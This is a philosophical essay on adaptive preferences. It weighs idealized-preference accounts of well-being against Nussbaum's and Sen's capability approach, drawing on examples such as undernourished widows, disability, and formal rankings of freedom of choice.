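The rich man who ate stale bread has what Brandt calls an exaggerated desire. Nussbaum asks how we could know that a desire for money or love is exaggerated without some idea of how much of it a person should have. Brandt could answer that "exaggerated" is only a label, and that the test is whether the desire fades once the man sees where it came from. This keeps values out of the test but gives no assurance that the desire will fade. The man might trace his thrift to the Depression and keep it because he thinks the Depression taught him something his family never had to learn.

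Nussbaum's best example is the SEWA videos that gave poor women the confidence to try new kinds of work. We consider the wants they formed an improvement. But a video can also teach women to hide in the house all day, and violent pornography can teach them that they exist for men to abuse. Nobody would say that a woman who had learned either lesson had discovered her true preferences. Nussbaum argues that we call only the SEWA videos enlightening because we already think that self-respect and economic independence are good. She doubts that any purely formal test could distinguish the two kinds of video.

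We can distinguish some of these influences by whether their message is true. A film of a vegetable vendor working as a film-maker proves that a vegetable vendor can do it, while the message of the pornography is false. But a film could make a viewer more timid without telling her anything untrue, for example if it followed women who took outside jobs, met with harassment and exhaustion, and were happier when they went home. A preference theorist will say that she should see both films and everything else that bears on her choice. That is a good reply, but it relies heavily on the idea of full information.

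### What entitles a subjectivist to idealize

On a subjectivist view, things are good for a person because she wants them. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why subjectivists should look past the wants she actually has. Someone who doubts her watch has reason to change the battery, because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch could never be wrong, and she would have no such reason. Likewise, improving people's wants makes sense if wants are a way of detecting what is good. But subjectivists say that wants determine what is good, so it is unclear what the improvement is for. Bliss's glasses raise the same difficulty, since an optician knows which letters are on the chart.

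Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealized wants give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but he thinks a theory needs some reason for its corrections besides getting the results we hoped for. We tend to find out more before deciding what is good for us, and he thinks we do this because we believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent answer. He concedes that subjectivists are in a better position if they openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

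Sobel replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information connects a desire to its real object. A woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. In one sense she wants only the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Sobel would give her what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option, including how it would feel. The forecast ensures that what she wants is something she could really get, but it includes no judgment about whether marriage is good.

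Sobel compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. Testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order and check that toothpaste isn't affecting the first taste. They can do all this double-blind, so that nobody knows which answer to hope for. They have to get right what each flavour is like for her to eat, but they don't assume that one flavour is the right one for her to like. Sobel admits that taste is an easy case for subjectivists. The example still shows that people can improve a procedure without relying on a prior view of the answer, which is all he needs from it. He adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

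Enoch also suspects that only a person's actual wants connect her good to her as she is. Sobel responds with the example of visitors to a town who ask the locals where to eat. He thinks it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask on the grounds that the wants she formed on hearing the answer might seem alien to her. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

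Sobel seems to have the better argument against Enoch, but his rationale covers only corrections that give a person a more accurate view of her options. It supports true beliefs and vivid acquaintance, and it supports removing fear or adding self-respect only where doing so makes her view more accurate. A servile person may know exactly what a better life would be like and still think it is not for her. The filter Sobel defends is therefore the kind that Nussbaum thinks is too weak.

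### Knowing what every life is like

Fifteen years earlier, Sobel had himself attacked full-information views in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), where he doubted that one person could grasp all the lives open to her from a single standpoint. One of his examples is a first kiss. To forecast all her possible first kisses perfectly, she would have to experience each as she would in the life it belongs to. But after several, she could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anybody.

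Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post that outlines the argument, distinguishes two ways of informing the agent. A "serial" agent experiences the lives one after another, so by the later ones she knows too much to live them as the real person would. An "amnesia" agent forgets each life before starting the next, but her verdicts at different times may contradict one another.

Connie Rosati (1995) raises a similar doubt about character. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means cultivating certain sensibilities or suppressing them. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality left with which to prefer either.

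Rosati also doubts that a real person would care what this advisor wanted. Suppose someone bluntly tells friends their faults and lacks the empathy to feel their discomfort. The advisor needs that empathy to understand the situation, but the blunt person may care no more about the resulting advice than someone who hates chocolate would care about the cravings of an imaginary self obsessed with it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be. If the blunt person would like to be kinder, the advice is relevant to something that person already cares about.

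Norlin observes that Rosati never quite proves the advisor impossible, and that her arguments do not count against a view that requires only as much information as the person can take in. Gwern suggests letting the advisor make mistakes, since no moral theory could meet a demand for perfect judgement. But if the advisor's wants are what make a life good, the advisor can be mistaken only about what the lives are like, not about how good they are. A commenter on the post more usefully suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would choose one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable for her. This may happen often. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealizing generates too many ideal selves to give determinate advice, though he thinks subjectivists can solve the problem.

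Jayamma could compare moulding bricks with carrying them by trying moulding for a month, without having to change what she values. The objection is more serious for Meera, because schooling would change her values. If we settle for less than full information in her case, we have to decide which facts to include. Sobel's forecast suggests including whatever gives her an accurate sense of either life, which is fairer than including whatever makes schooling look good.

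Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a hidden value elsewhere, in Railton's idea of asking the informed self for advice. Suppose the informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. We would conclude that the informed self perversely wants the actual self to suffer, not that hard work is good for him. To get sensible advice, we have to assume that the advisor is benevolent. But being benevolent to someone means wanting what is good for him, which is what the theory was supposed to define. This circularity matters most for people like Mrinal. If she thinks she is worth little and knowledge does not change that, her informed self may not want much for her either.

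### How much value each filter assumes

The possible filters differ a good deal in how much they assume.

| Filter | What it assumes | Whom it may leave resigned |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | Wants should fit what their objects are really like | Someone who knows all about better work and thinks it is not for her |
| Valid inference | A person's beliefs and wants should be consistent | Someone whose low hopes are perfectly consistent |
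| Vivid experience | We can say which experiences give a fair picture | Someone who tries the better work and still feels out of place |
| Absence of fear | Choices made in fear represent a person less well | Someone calm and resigned |
| Self-respect | She matters as much as anyone else | Nobody whose resignation depends on thinking she matters less |

The demands for true beliefs and valid inference are norms, but not norms about the good. A rule against contradicting oneself does not specify what anyone should want. These two filters may also correct more preferences than Nussbaum's argument suggests. She notes that a woman who gets too little education may have a sound general wish for a flourishing life, while false beliefs distort her particular wish to leave school. Correcting those beliefs would then be enough. But as Becker points out, too little training makes people less productive,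 so a belief that discourages her from schooling may be true by the time anyone checks it. Correcting her beliefs therefore requires a forecast of what she could do after training, as well as an account of what she can do now.

*Fear* is harder to classify. A defender can say that calm is a condition of good reasoning because frightened people think badly, and this is often right. But Vasanti had good reason to be afraid, and a version of her who felt no fear might understand her position less well. The filter should presumably remove only fear that is out of proportion to the danger. Judging that means weighing a beating against destitution, which again raises Brandt's problem of what counts as exaggerated. We could avoid bringing in other people's values by asking Vasanti to do the weighing herself in a calmer moment, but she may have had few of those.

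*Self-respect* depends partly on factual beliefs. If a woman wrongly thinks she could never learn a skilled job, the filter for true beliefs can correct that, but it leaves in place the belief that she matters less than other people. Harsanyi can say this belief is wrong too, because his utilitarianism gives equal weight to everyone's interests. That premise is about how people should treat one another, not what makes a life go well, but it is still a moral premise, and nobody's preferences established it.

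### A defeat or a hybrid

Anyone who adds self-respect to the filter can no longer claim, as Brandt does, to use only preferences, facts and logic. Arneson's basket would also no longer be quite empty. And a defender could not explain why self-respect is good by saying that people would want it after passing the filter, because the filter would have given it to them.

Even so, much of the preference view survives. The conditions specify the state a person must be in for her preferences to have authority, but she still decides what to prefer. Two calm, informed and self-respecting people can choose differently between history and mathematics, or between work at the kiln and domestic service.

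A demanding filter overlaps with Nussbaum's list on practical reason, education, safety from assault and the social basis of self-respect. It does not cover play, other species or property, so whether those are good for someone still depends on what she wants, and "collapses" is therefore too strong a word. Nussbaum also accepts that some procedures, such as those of Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and Jean Hampton, deliberately build in moral ideals, and she expects substantial agreement between these and her own approach. A preference theorist can reasonably do the same, but can then no longer say that the capability theorist's values were unnecessary.

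A preference theorist can also accept Nussbaum's doubt that anyone could estimate idealized preferences without an independent idea of the good. An official who cannot observe what an idealized Jayamma would prefer might use a list of capabilities as a rule of thumb for estimating it, even if those preferences are ultimately what make things good for Jayamma.

A defender who dislikes the hybrid could argue that a person needs self-respect to answer the right question. A servile woman who is asked what would be good for her may instead say what she thinks she is entitled to ask for. Requiring self-respect would then be like rinsing away the toothpaste before the ice-cream test, and would bring in no claim about the good. This argument fits Mrinal well, since she says that women like her are ashamed to be upset. It is less convincing for a woman who understands the question, feels no shame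 and still says that she wants nothing more.

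## Whether deprivation can survive full reflection

A counterexample to the claim that idealized preferences and capabilities always give the same verdict could be someone who understands what better food or work would do for her, feels no shame, and still wants no more than she has. But such a person is surprisingly hard to describe.

Suppose that Sarala, who has been a widow for twenty years, is undernourished. She ate well while her husband was alive, so she knows what eating well is like. A doctor has explained what hunger is doing to her body, and she believes him. She reasons well, and nobody frightens her. But she thinks widows should eat little, and she doesn't want more food or an easier way to get it.

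An observer could easily misread a woman like Sarala. LibreTexts lists three mistakes that the philosopher Serene Khader warns against in diagnosing adaptive preferences. The observer may blame a woman's psychology when the obstacle is outside her, for example if she has stopped asking for rice because the shop has none. The observer may also overlook a trade-off. If Sarala goes without so that her grandchildren can eat, she presumably wants enough food for all of them. Or the observer may fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of living well. A nun who fasts is hungry too, but we do not usually think anything has gone wrong for her.

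So we have to add that food is available, that Sarala's share would not reduce anyone else's, and that she does not regard her hunger as a sacrifice for some higher aim. Probably few real people fit this description.

### What to say about Sarala

A defender of preferences can say that the filter was too weak and that Sarala has not really passed it. Harsanyi could argue that twenty years of hearing how little a widow needs have left her in a poor state of mind for deciding. Her preference would probably also count as adaptive under Khader's definition, which LibreTexts quotes. Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that did not favour her flourishing, and we think she would not have formed it in better ones. But a pure preference theorist cannot use this definition, because it relies on an idea of flourishing.

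A defender can instead accept that Sarala is not badly off in this respect. Arneson's view implies this if her preference survives his conditions, because it counts only her own considered evaluations. Baber accepts a similar conclusion about women who know the alternatives and still prefer a rule that permits wife-beating, and Harsanyi accepts one about the drug user who thinks carefully and keeps using. The position is consistent, but it means that the doctor has found nothing bad for Sarala, as long as she would also accept the illness that hunger brings.

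Sen and Nussbaum hold that such a person is still deprived. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, writes that an underfed or overworked person is "deeply deprived no matter what the utility metrics say". But he is arguing directly against measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desire, and most of his explanations for why deprived people want little describe people whom a filter could help. They may not know that society could change, or they may have given up hope.

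Sen also says that deprived people may come to accept the established order as legitimate. Someone can make this moral judgement while being right about all the facts. If anyone's deprivation survives full reflection, this judgement is probably the reason, as it is for Sarala.

### Sour grapes and ordinary adjustment

The term "adaptive preference" suggests that the fault in Sarala's preference lies in how she acquired it. Elster uses the fox and the grapes to describe how such a preference forms. Wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable, and the fox relieves the discomfort, without noticing, by ceasing to want it. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training one's own character, from manipulation by someone else, and from wishful thinking, which changes how a person sees her situation but not what she wants.

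The fox is a poor model for Sarala. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) describes him as falsely believing that the grapes are too sour for foxes, which someone could correct by giving him a grape. Begon explains that later philosophers have looked for a subtler fault: some say his change of heart must be unconscious to work at all, and others say it fits badly with his other views about how sweet fruit should be. But Sarala can say where her idea of a widow's life comes from, and it fits everything else she believes.

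Elster also proposes a practical test. If I want to do something and am free to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped my want. By this test, Sarala's wish to eat little stops being suspect once somebody offers her food. That seems wrong, because a habit can outlast the scarcity or custom that produced it.

In other cases Elster is too suspicious of people who give up desires they can't satisfy, as Nussbaum's example of giving up her hope of becoming an opera singer suggests. He thinks we can judge people's autonomy by how many things they want to do but are not free to do. By that measure, a short man who never stops longing to play professional basketball shows more autonomy than one who takes up something else.

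Adaptation cannot be a defect in itself, since we all adapt to the bodies and talents we have. Elster's real concern was with people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality or material comfort. Nussbaum argues that they differ from the basketball player in what they gave up, because people have a right to political equality but not to a sporting career. On her view, we should worry about Sarala because of what she has stopped wanting, regardless of how she stopped wanting it.

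### The widows near Calcutta

The best-known evidence that deprived people may not complain is a 1944 health survey near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) probably published the original results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Nussbaum reports that 45.6 per cent of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Begon, citing Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities*, gives the same figure for widows but 48.5 per cent for widowers. The 45.6 per cent figure probably includes only the widowers who answered "indifferent". No widows gave that answer, which Sen considers the more subjective of the two.

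The discrepancy does not affect Sen's argument, but the survey has other limits. Respondents rated their health, and a widow can rate hers as good and still want more to eat. The comparison also requires an independent measure of how healthy these people were, but Nussbaum offers only a generalisation about widows. Some of the gap may come from the men, since Nussbaum suggests that people used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented when the person who did so is gone.

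Sixty years later the pattern had reversed. Agrawal and Keshri (2014), in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, used a national survey from 2004 and found illness 13 per cent more common among older widows than among older widowers. The widows were also much less likely to seek treatment for the illnesses they reported. The two surveys differ too much to show what changed. But widows evidently do sometimes notice that they are ill, and those in the later survey may have lacked money or permission to see a doctor.

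Sen also cites evidence that does not depend on women's reports of their own health. Given similar food and medical care, women tend to live longer than men. In the 1980s, Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while India had 93. If India had matched the average African ratio, it would have had about 30 million more women. These numbers show how much harm can occur in a society where many women do not think of themselves as having separate interests. They are weaker evidence about whether deprivation can survive reflection, since most of the missing women would presumably have wanted to live.

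Wanting little can also help keep a woman poor. Sen describes a household as a group whose members all gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests over how to divide the gains. If a woman gives little weight to her own welfare, she will tend to settle for a smaller share, other things being equal. She may then have less schooling and fewer ways of supporting herself, which weakens her position the next time the gains are divided.

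### Information, options and reflection

The women in Andhra Pradesh who began to demand clean water seem to show what happens when people reflect. Nussbaum distinguishes two changes: they came to see that their situation was bad, and that they were citizens with a right to something better. When she asked what the biggest change had been, they answered at once, almost in chorus, that they were cleaner now. Their quick agreement may show how obvious the improvement was, or how well they had learned the programme's message.

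The programme did more than inform the women. It may have made them think that officials would listen, and Nussbaum says that it worked from an idea of how human beings ought to live. There is no comparison with similar villages to show which of these changed the women's view. The case shows that severe deprivation can stop seeming normal quite quickly, but it cannot show that thinking harder about the same facts and options would have been enough to bring about that change.

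A randomized trial in rural Ethiopia comes closer to separating these influences. For *The Future in Mind* (2014), the economists Tanguy Bernard, Stefan Dercon, Kate Orkin and Alemayehu Seyoum Taffesse invited randomly chosen people to watch documentaries about others from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or small business without outside help. A second group watched an entertainment programme, and a third group only answered the survey. Six months later, aspirations had risen among people invited to the documentaries but not in the other groups. The documentaries also affected saving, borrowing and spending on children's schooling.

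The films gave nobody land or money, so their effects show that people had been aiming lower than their circumstances forced them to. The trial does not settle whether viewers learned what was possible or gained confidence. The effects were larger for people whose aspirations were already higher. This is some reason to doubt that information alone will raise the aspirations of the most resigned people, although watching documentaries for an evening involves much less than full reflection.

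Other research looks at people who already have an option. Tania Burchardt analysed the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in that year. According to LibreTexts, she found that among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. A capability theorist who looks only at what these teenagers were able to do may attribute a decision to leave to free choice. But the study does not show whether the early leavers would still have left after learning what more schooling might do for them.

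LibreTexts also quotes David Clark, who writes on development, as saying that the evidence gives "only limited support" to claims about adaptation to poverty. None of these studies identifies a Sarala, but that is not strong evidence that she does not exist, because none of the researchers set out to give people full information, let them think it over and record who still wanted nothing more.

### Disability and the life one knows

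Disabled people are a more promising test case, because many have thought hard about their lives and some have lived both with and without a disability. For *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. More than half of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders tend to expect such lives to go badly.

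People can rate their lives highly and still want a capability they lack, as when someone who uses a wheelchair loves her life but wishes she could walk. Begon notes that researchers studying disabled people's preferences usually ask them about their own well-being, and knew of no research on whether people come to reject the capabilities they are missing. So the interviews are good evidence against pitying disabled people, but they do not show how many have stopped wanting the missing capability.

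The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks that the capability approach treats such people unfairly. On the reading that Begon reports, Barnes argues as follows:

1. Nussbaum's list includes goods such as bodily health and the use of the senses.
2. A physical disability is, on that approach, the absence of one or more of these goods.
3. So a disabled life cannot be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability.
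4. A disabled person who is content with her life therefore prefers something worse, and the capability theorist will dismiss her preference as adaptive.

One of Sen's own examples gives Barnes some support. In the passage where he says that undernourishment matters whether or not a person minds it, Sen also mentions being unable to lead a normal life because of "some handicap". Many disabled people would agree with him about undernourishment but object to comparing it with disability.

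Barnes would distrust preferences that result from mistreatment, such as those of a battered wife, but not those that result from facts about who a person is. On this view, being disabled is like being gay. It may make life harder in some societies, but a person who is glad of it is not deceiving herself. This view avoids condescending to disabled people. But knowing that a trait is part of who someone is doesn't tell us whether it deprives her of something important, and chronic pain can be as much a part of a person as deafness is.

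Begon thinks that Barnes misdescribes what most disabled people lack. A person can use their senses without having all five. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote of a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". Deaf people may lose the central capabilities of education, work and political influence when others make no provision for them, but society can restore these. Being unable to hear music is more like being tone-deaf, which nobody regards as a matter of justice. On this account, many disabled people can have every capability on Nussbaum's list, and they can prefer their lives without rejecting anything on it.

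It follows that if society removed every such barrier, deaf people would have no claim in justice to a cure. Begon accepts this but expects some deaf people to object. Suppose that one of them, after full reflection, would love to hear music. Her inability to hear it is a loss on an idealized-preference view, but it gives her no claim in justice on Begon's theory, because the list of central capabilities leaves it out.

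### A guide to one's good and a guide to justice

Severe paralysis and chronic pain are harder, because on Begon's account they take away central capabilities however well society behaves. For these cases, and for the widows near Calcutta, Begon separates two ways in which a preference can mislead. It may be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, which makes it "well-being adaptive". Or it may be a poor guide to what people are entitled to, which makes it "justice adaptive". A preference can have either fault without the other:

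| Whose preference | Poor guide to the person's own good? | Poor guide to what justice requires? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostage who no longer wants to be free | Yes | Yes |
| The fox who gives up on the grapes | Yes | No, since nobody owes him grapes |
| A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat | No | Yes |
| Someone who wants enough to eat | No | No |

The important case is the hungry widow, who may be choosing sensibly given how little food there is. Begon sees no need to call her irrational. But her willingness to go without doesn't justify spending the health budget on widowers, or on other widows who complain more. Officials can set her preference aside when they decide what people are owed and still respect her judgement about her own life.

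Begon would treat a preference as unreliable evidence about justice if the person formed it without at least a minimum level of the central capabilities. This avoids the circularity in Nussbaum's view, because people need only have had the chance to use a capability, not to value it, for their opinion of it to count. Begon would therefore count the opinion of a woman who prefers to depend on her husband, if she could have earned her own living.

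The case for the rule is less clear when someone loses a capability. Suppose a man is paralysed at forty and gradually stops caring about moving around. He formed his present preference without mobility, so Begon's rule excludes it. But the reason for the rule was that people should not reject opportunities they have never experienced, and he could move around for forty years. He may know more than most people who can walk about how life with mobility compares to life without it. Begon also argues that a few people with very unusual lives should not be able to veto a capability that everyone else considers central. That is reasonable, but we can refuse them a veto without ignoring what they know.

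### Whether this concedes well-being to preferences

The widow prefers hunger to watching her children starve, which shows only that hunger is the better of two bad options. If there were enough food for everyone, she would want to eat, and both preference theories and the capability approach would agree that she was better off eating. Her example therefore does not show that preferences settle how well a person's life is going while capabilities settle what society owes her, as Begon's distinction may seem to imply.

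Begon also treats the widow differently from the fox. The test for whether a preference is bad for someone is whether she would be better off if she gave it up and got what she then wanted. Begon imagines that the fox can reach the grapes, but keeps the food shortage in place for the widow. If we imagine enough food for her whole family, she too would be better off wanting food and getting it, so her preference would also be a poor guide to her own good. Begon later comes close to saying this, allowing that the widows might be better off if they preferred and achieved better health.

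The case of the paralysed man comes closer to a real concession to the preference view. Begon allows that someone like him may come to prefer "more cerebral pleasures", so that he would be no better off if he wanted mobility again and got it. His preferences then seem to affect what is good for him, as the idealized-preference view implies. But a capability theorist can also explain this without treating preferences as decisive. The man has found other worthwhile things to do, and they may give him as much as he lost.

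So Begon's answer leaves the dispute about well-being open, but it shows that a capability theorist could lose that dispute, at least about people like the paralysed man, and still say that society owes everyone the central capabilities. A defender of preferences could support much the same policy, since most informed people want to be able to eat and move about, and officials cannot examine everyone's considered wishes. That defender would find it harder to say why the policy should matter to Sarala herself, if we know that she would never want what it provides.

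Most people will probably find it easier to believe that the paralysed man is not badly off than to believe the same of Sarala. This is odd on a pure preference view, because we can suppose that both have thought equally carefully and are equally content. The difference seems to be that he has replaced much of what he lost, while she is still hungry and has gained nothing to make up for it.

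## Whether options a person never chooses have value

Sarala eats little although there is more food in the kitchen. If someone took the extra food away and she ate the same meals and did not mind, a capability theorist could still say that she had lost a real opportunity. A defender of preferences has to either explain how an option could matter to someone who never takes it or deny that it matters.

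Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, compares two people who go without food. One has nothing to eat, and the other has plenty but is fasting. If we describe what they do simply as not eating, their functionings are the same and only their option sets differ. Yet only the second person can fast, Sen argues, because "self-denial is not possible when there is nothing to sacrifice." If her food disappeared, she would still eat nothing but would no longer be fasting.

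The contrast does not always help the capability theorist. Sarala's options are like those of the person who fasts, since she could eat more if she chose. Anyone who still thinks she is deprived has to look at how well nourished she is, or argue that twenty years of custom have left her without a real opportunity to eat more. An official who checks only whether people have food could overlook her.

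### The best option in the set

Economists usually take an option set to be worth as much as the best option in it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates this rule with Jill, a new graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer. Suppose engineering is worth 10 to her, teaching 8 and law 6. With all three careers open, her option set is worth 10. If society removes engineering because it considers the work inappropriate for women, the set is worth only 8, so the rule implies that Jill is worse off. But if society closes every career except engineering, the set is still worth 10, because under this rule the careers she would not choose add nothing, however many or however good they are.

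Sen points out that standard economics treats consumers the same way. If a shopper lost every option she could afford except what she was going to buy anyway, the theory would treat her as exactly as well off as before. He warns against concluding that she would be just as free. How free she is, how much her freedom contributes to her well-being, and how much weight society should give it are separate questions. Someone could agree that closing the other careers makes Jill less free and still deny that it makes her worse off.

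### Spare options as insurance

People often keep options open because they may change their minds. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who never prefer a smaller set of options to a larger one that contains it, and may prefer having two options to having either one alone. He proved that such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, give the example of someone who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner, and so may want both to be available.

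In a simple version of the idea, we list the tastes a person might have, find what the best available option would be worth to her under each, and average the results according to how likely each taste is:

value of a set = sum over tastes of (chance of the taste) × (worth of the best option under it)

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a woman at the kiln will prefer carrying bricks next year, so that carrying will be worth 10 to her and moulding 6. There is a 20 per cent chance that she will prefer moulding, so that carrying will be worth 4 and moulding 10. If she can only carry, her option set is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. If she can only mould, it is worth 6.8. If she can do either, it is worth 10, because she can choose whichever she turns out to prefer. Adding the option of moulding to carrying is therefore worth 1.2 to her, even though she will probably never take it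 up.

The value of the offer shrinks as she becomes more certain:

| Chance that she will prefer moulding | Carrying only | Carrying or moulding | Value of the extra option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 8.8 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1 per cent | 9.94 | 10 | 0.06 |
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If she is certain that she will prefer carrying, the standard rule applies again. Similarly, someone who is certain she will fast until evening does not need the food in her kitchen as insurance against changing her mind, but without that food she could not fast.

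People can also be wrong about their future tastes. Ahn and Sarver describe cases in which a person completely overlooks some of them. A woman who cannot imagine wanting to mould bricks might put the chance at zero and see no point in an offer of training, even though the true chance is 20 per cent. Better information would correct this mistake. But someone with all the relevant facts would know her future tastes, and if she knew that she would want to go on carrying bricks, she would have no use for insurance against a change in her tastes. Railton's ideal advisor would know this too, and would have no reason to want that insurance for her. So the more fully we idealize a person's preferences, the less this argument supports valuing options she will never use.

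### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, try to measure freedom without using preferences at all. They start from three axioms:

1. *No choice:* any two sets that contain only one option each offer equal freedom.
2. *More is better:* two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. *Independence:* if we add the same new option to two sets, or remove the same option from both, their ranking does not change.

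Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they imply that we must measure freedom by counting options. By the first axiom, a woman who can only carry bricks is as free as one who can only mould them. If we offer weaving to both, the third axiom implies that they are still equally free, so carrying and weaving together offer as much freedom as moulding and weaving. By the same reasoning, moulding and weaving offer as much as moulding and sewing. Carrying and weaving therefore offer as much as moulding and sewing, though the two sets have no job in common. We can repeat these steps for sets of any size, and the second axiom ensures that a larger set offers more freedom than a smaller one.

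If freedom depends only on the number of options, a choice between three backbreaking jobs offers more freedom than a single good job. An owner could also increase a woman's freedom by letting her choose whether to carry bricks on a blue cloth or a red one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options a "naive principle".

Foster traces the result mainly to the first axiom, which treats all sets with a single option as equal. He weakens the other two, so that an extra option need not increase freedom and removing the same option from two sets may change how they compare. The rankings that satisfy the weaker axioms still depend only on the number of options, though some ignore options beyond a certain number. To avoid counting, we have to reject the first axiom. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, illustrate the problem with it by comparing someone who can have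 only a good apple with someone who can have only a rotten one.

The axiom makes some sense as a claim about freedom, because neither person has a choice of apples, but it is hopeless as a claim about well-being, and a preference theorist would never accept it as one. We could instead count options only to break ties between sets whose best options are equally good. Jill would then be better off with all three careers open than with engineering alone. But the same rule implies that she would be better off with engineering and a job she would hate than with engineering alone.

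### Counting only what someone could reasonably want

Several economists, including Pattanaik and Xu in later work and Robert Sugden, have proposed using a range of preferences that a person could reasonably have. This would let us ignore rotten apples. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, give a general rule that covers many such proposals. They call an option *essential* in a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. For example, we could treat an option as essential if at least one reasonable person would rank it first among those available. To compare sets A and B, we pool their options, find which are essential in the pool, and see which set contains more of them. In symbols, where E picks out the essential options and # counts them, A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if

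#[E(A ∪ B) ∩ A] ≥ #[E(A ∪ B) ∩ B]

If every option is essential, the rule amounts to counting options. If we consult a single ranking and only its favourite is essential, the rule amounts to comparing the best option in each set. The result therefore depends heavily on whose preferences we include.

The rule can also rank sets of options in a circle. Suppose one good moulding job is better in every respect than three poor ones at other kilns. Each poor job would be some reasonable person's first choice if the good one were not available, and other reasonable people would rather sell vegetables or sew than do any moulding. The three poor jobs then beat selling vegetables and sewing by three to two, and selling vegetables and sewing beat the good job by two to one. But the good job beats the three poor jobs by one to nil, because no reasonable person would take any of them if she could have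 the good one. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example with this structure, and take such results as a sign that ranking sets by freedom requires knowing more than which options are essential.

### Bob and the medical schools

In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) uses the Puppe-Xu rule to show what happens when a person's preferences adapt. Bob can be a doctor or a farmer, and he would rather be a doctor. Then a new government bans all universities that teach medicine, and Bob comes to prefer farming.

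Suppose an option is essential only if Bob ranks it first among all the options he had before or after the ban. Before the ban, he could choose medicine or farming, and now he can choose only farming. By his original preferences, only medicine is essential. He had one essential option before the ban and has none now, so the ban made him less free. By his adapted preferences, only farming is essential. He had one essential option before the ban and still has one, so the ban did not reduce his freedom. Most philosophers find this unacceptable, because Bob cannot undo the ban's effect on his freedom just by changing what he wants.

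If we count every career that a reasonable person could prefer, medicine stays essential, and the old set wins by two to one whatever Bob now thinks. But we have to say which preferences are reasonable. We could include every preference found in Bob's society, though if the schools stay closed for long enough, perhaps nobody will want to be a doctor. We could instead ask what a sensible person might want, but Costella points out that people disagree about that. The philosopher Constanze Binder would derive Bob's reasonable preferences from his own deeper values. Costella objects that Bob may not know how each of his values ranks each option, and that outsiders would find this even harder to work out.

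### Saying no as self-expression

Costella thinks we can do without reasonable preferences if we ask why unchosen options matter. Drawing on Scanlon, she argues that choosing allows people to express what they care about, and that they can do this only if they have something to reject. Bob's decision to farm expresses more about him if he could have been a doctor. An unchosen option adds to this *self-expressive value* if it meets three conditions:

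1. The person can compare it with her favourite, all things considered. Bob can compare farming with medicine, but not with being the number nine.
2. She is not indifferent between them. Someone who would happily toss a coin between an espresso and an americano expresses nothing by picking one.
3. It is not worse in every way she cares about. Bob gains no further chance to express himself from the option of someone beating him to death, because nothing he cares about favours it.

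Medicine passes all three tests even after Bob has adapted. He can compare it with farming, he is not indifferent between them, and it still serves something he cares about, such as helping the sick. Both careers are therefore essential, so the set he had before the ban ranks higher, with two essential options to one, whether we use his preferences from before or after he adapted. The solution also explains Sen's example well. A hungry person who fasts has a reason to eat and overrides it, so her fast expresses something partly because there is food she refuses.

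Costella's account has an odd result if Bob adapts only halfway. Suppose he stops preferring medicine but does not yet prefer farming, and would let a coin decide. Medicine then fails the second condition, so he loses no self-expressive value when it is banned. The ban would harm Bob in this respect while he preferred medicine, stop harming him when he became indifferent, and harm him again once he preferred farming. Costella can reply that freedom has other kinds of value, but a full account of Bob's loss would then have to include them.

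As Costella acknowledges, the third condition requires information beyond Bob's overall preferences, because we need to know whether anything he cares about favours medicine. She thinks adaptation of Bob's kind guarantees that something does, since most accounts of adaptive preferences suppose that a person still ranks the options the same way on each particular concern and changes only the weight given to each. This guarantee does not cover deeper adaptation, such as Costella's example of a woman in a conservative society who has come to think a mini-skirt worse than a long dress in every respect. Sarala could be in a similar position. The meal she refuses adds to her self-expression if she gives her health any weight, but if nothing she cares about favours eating more, then on this account she loses nothing when the food is taken away.

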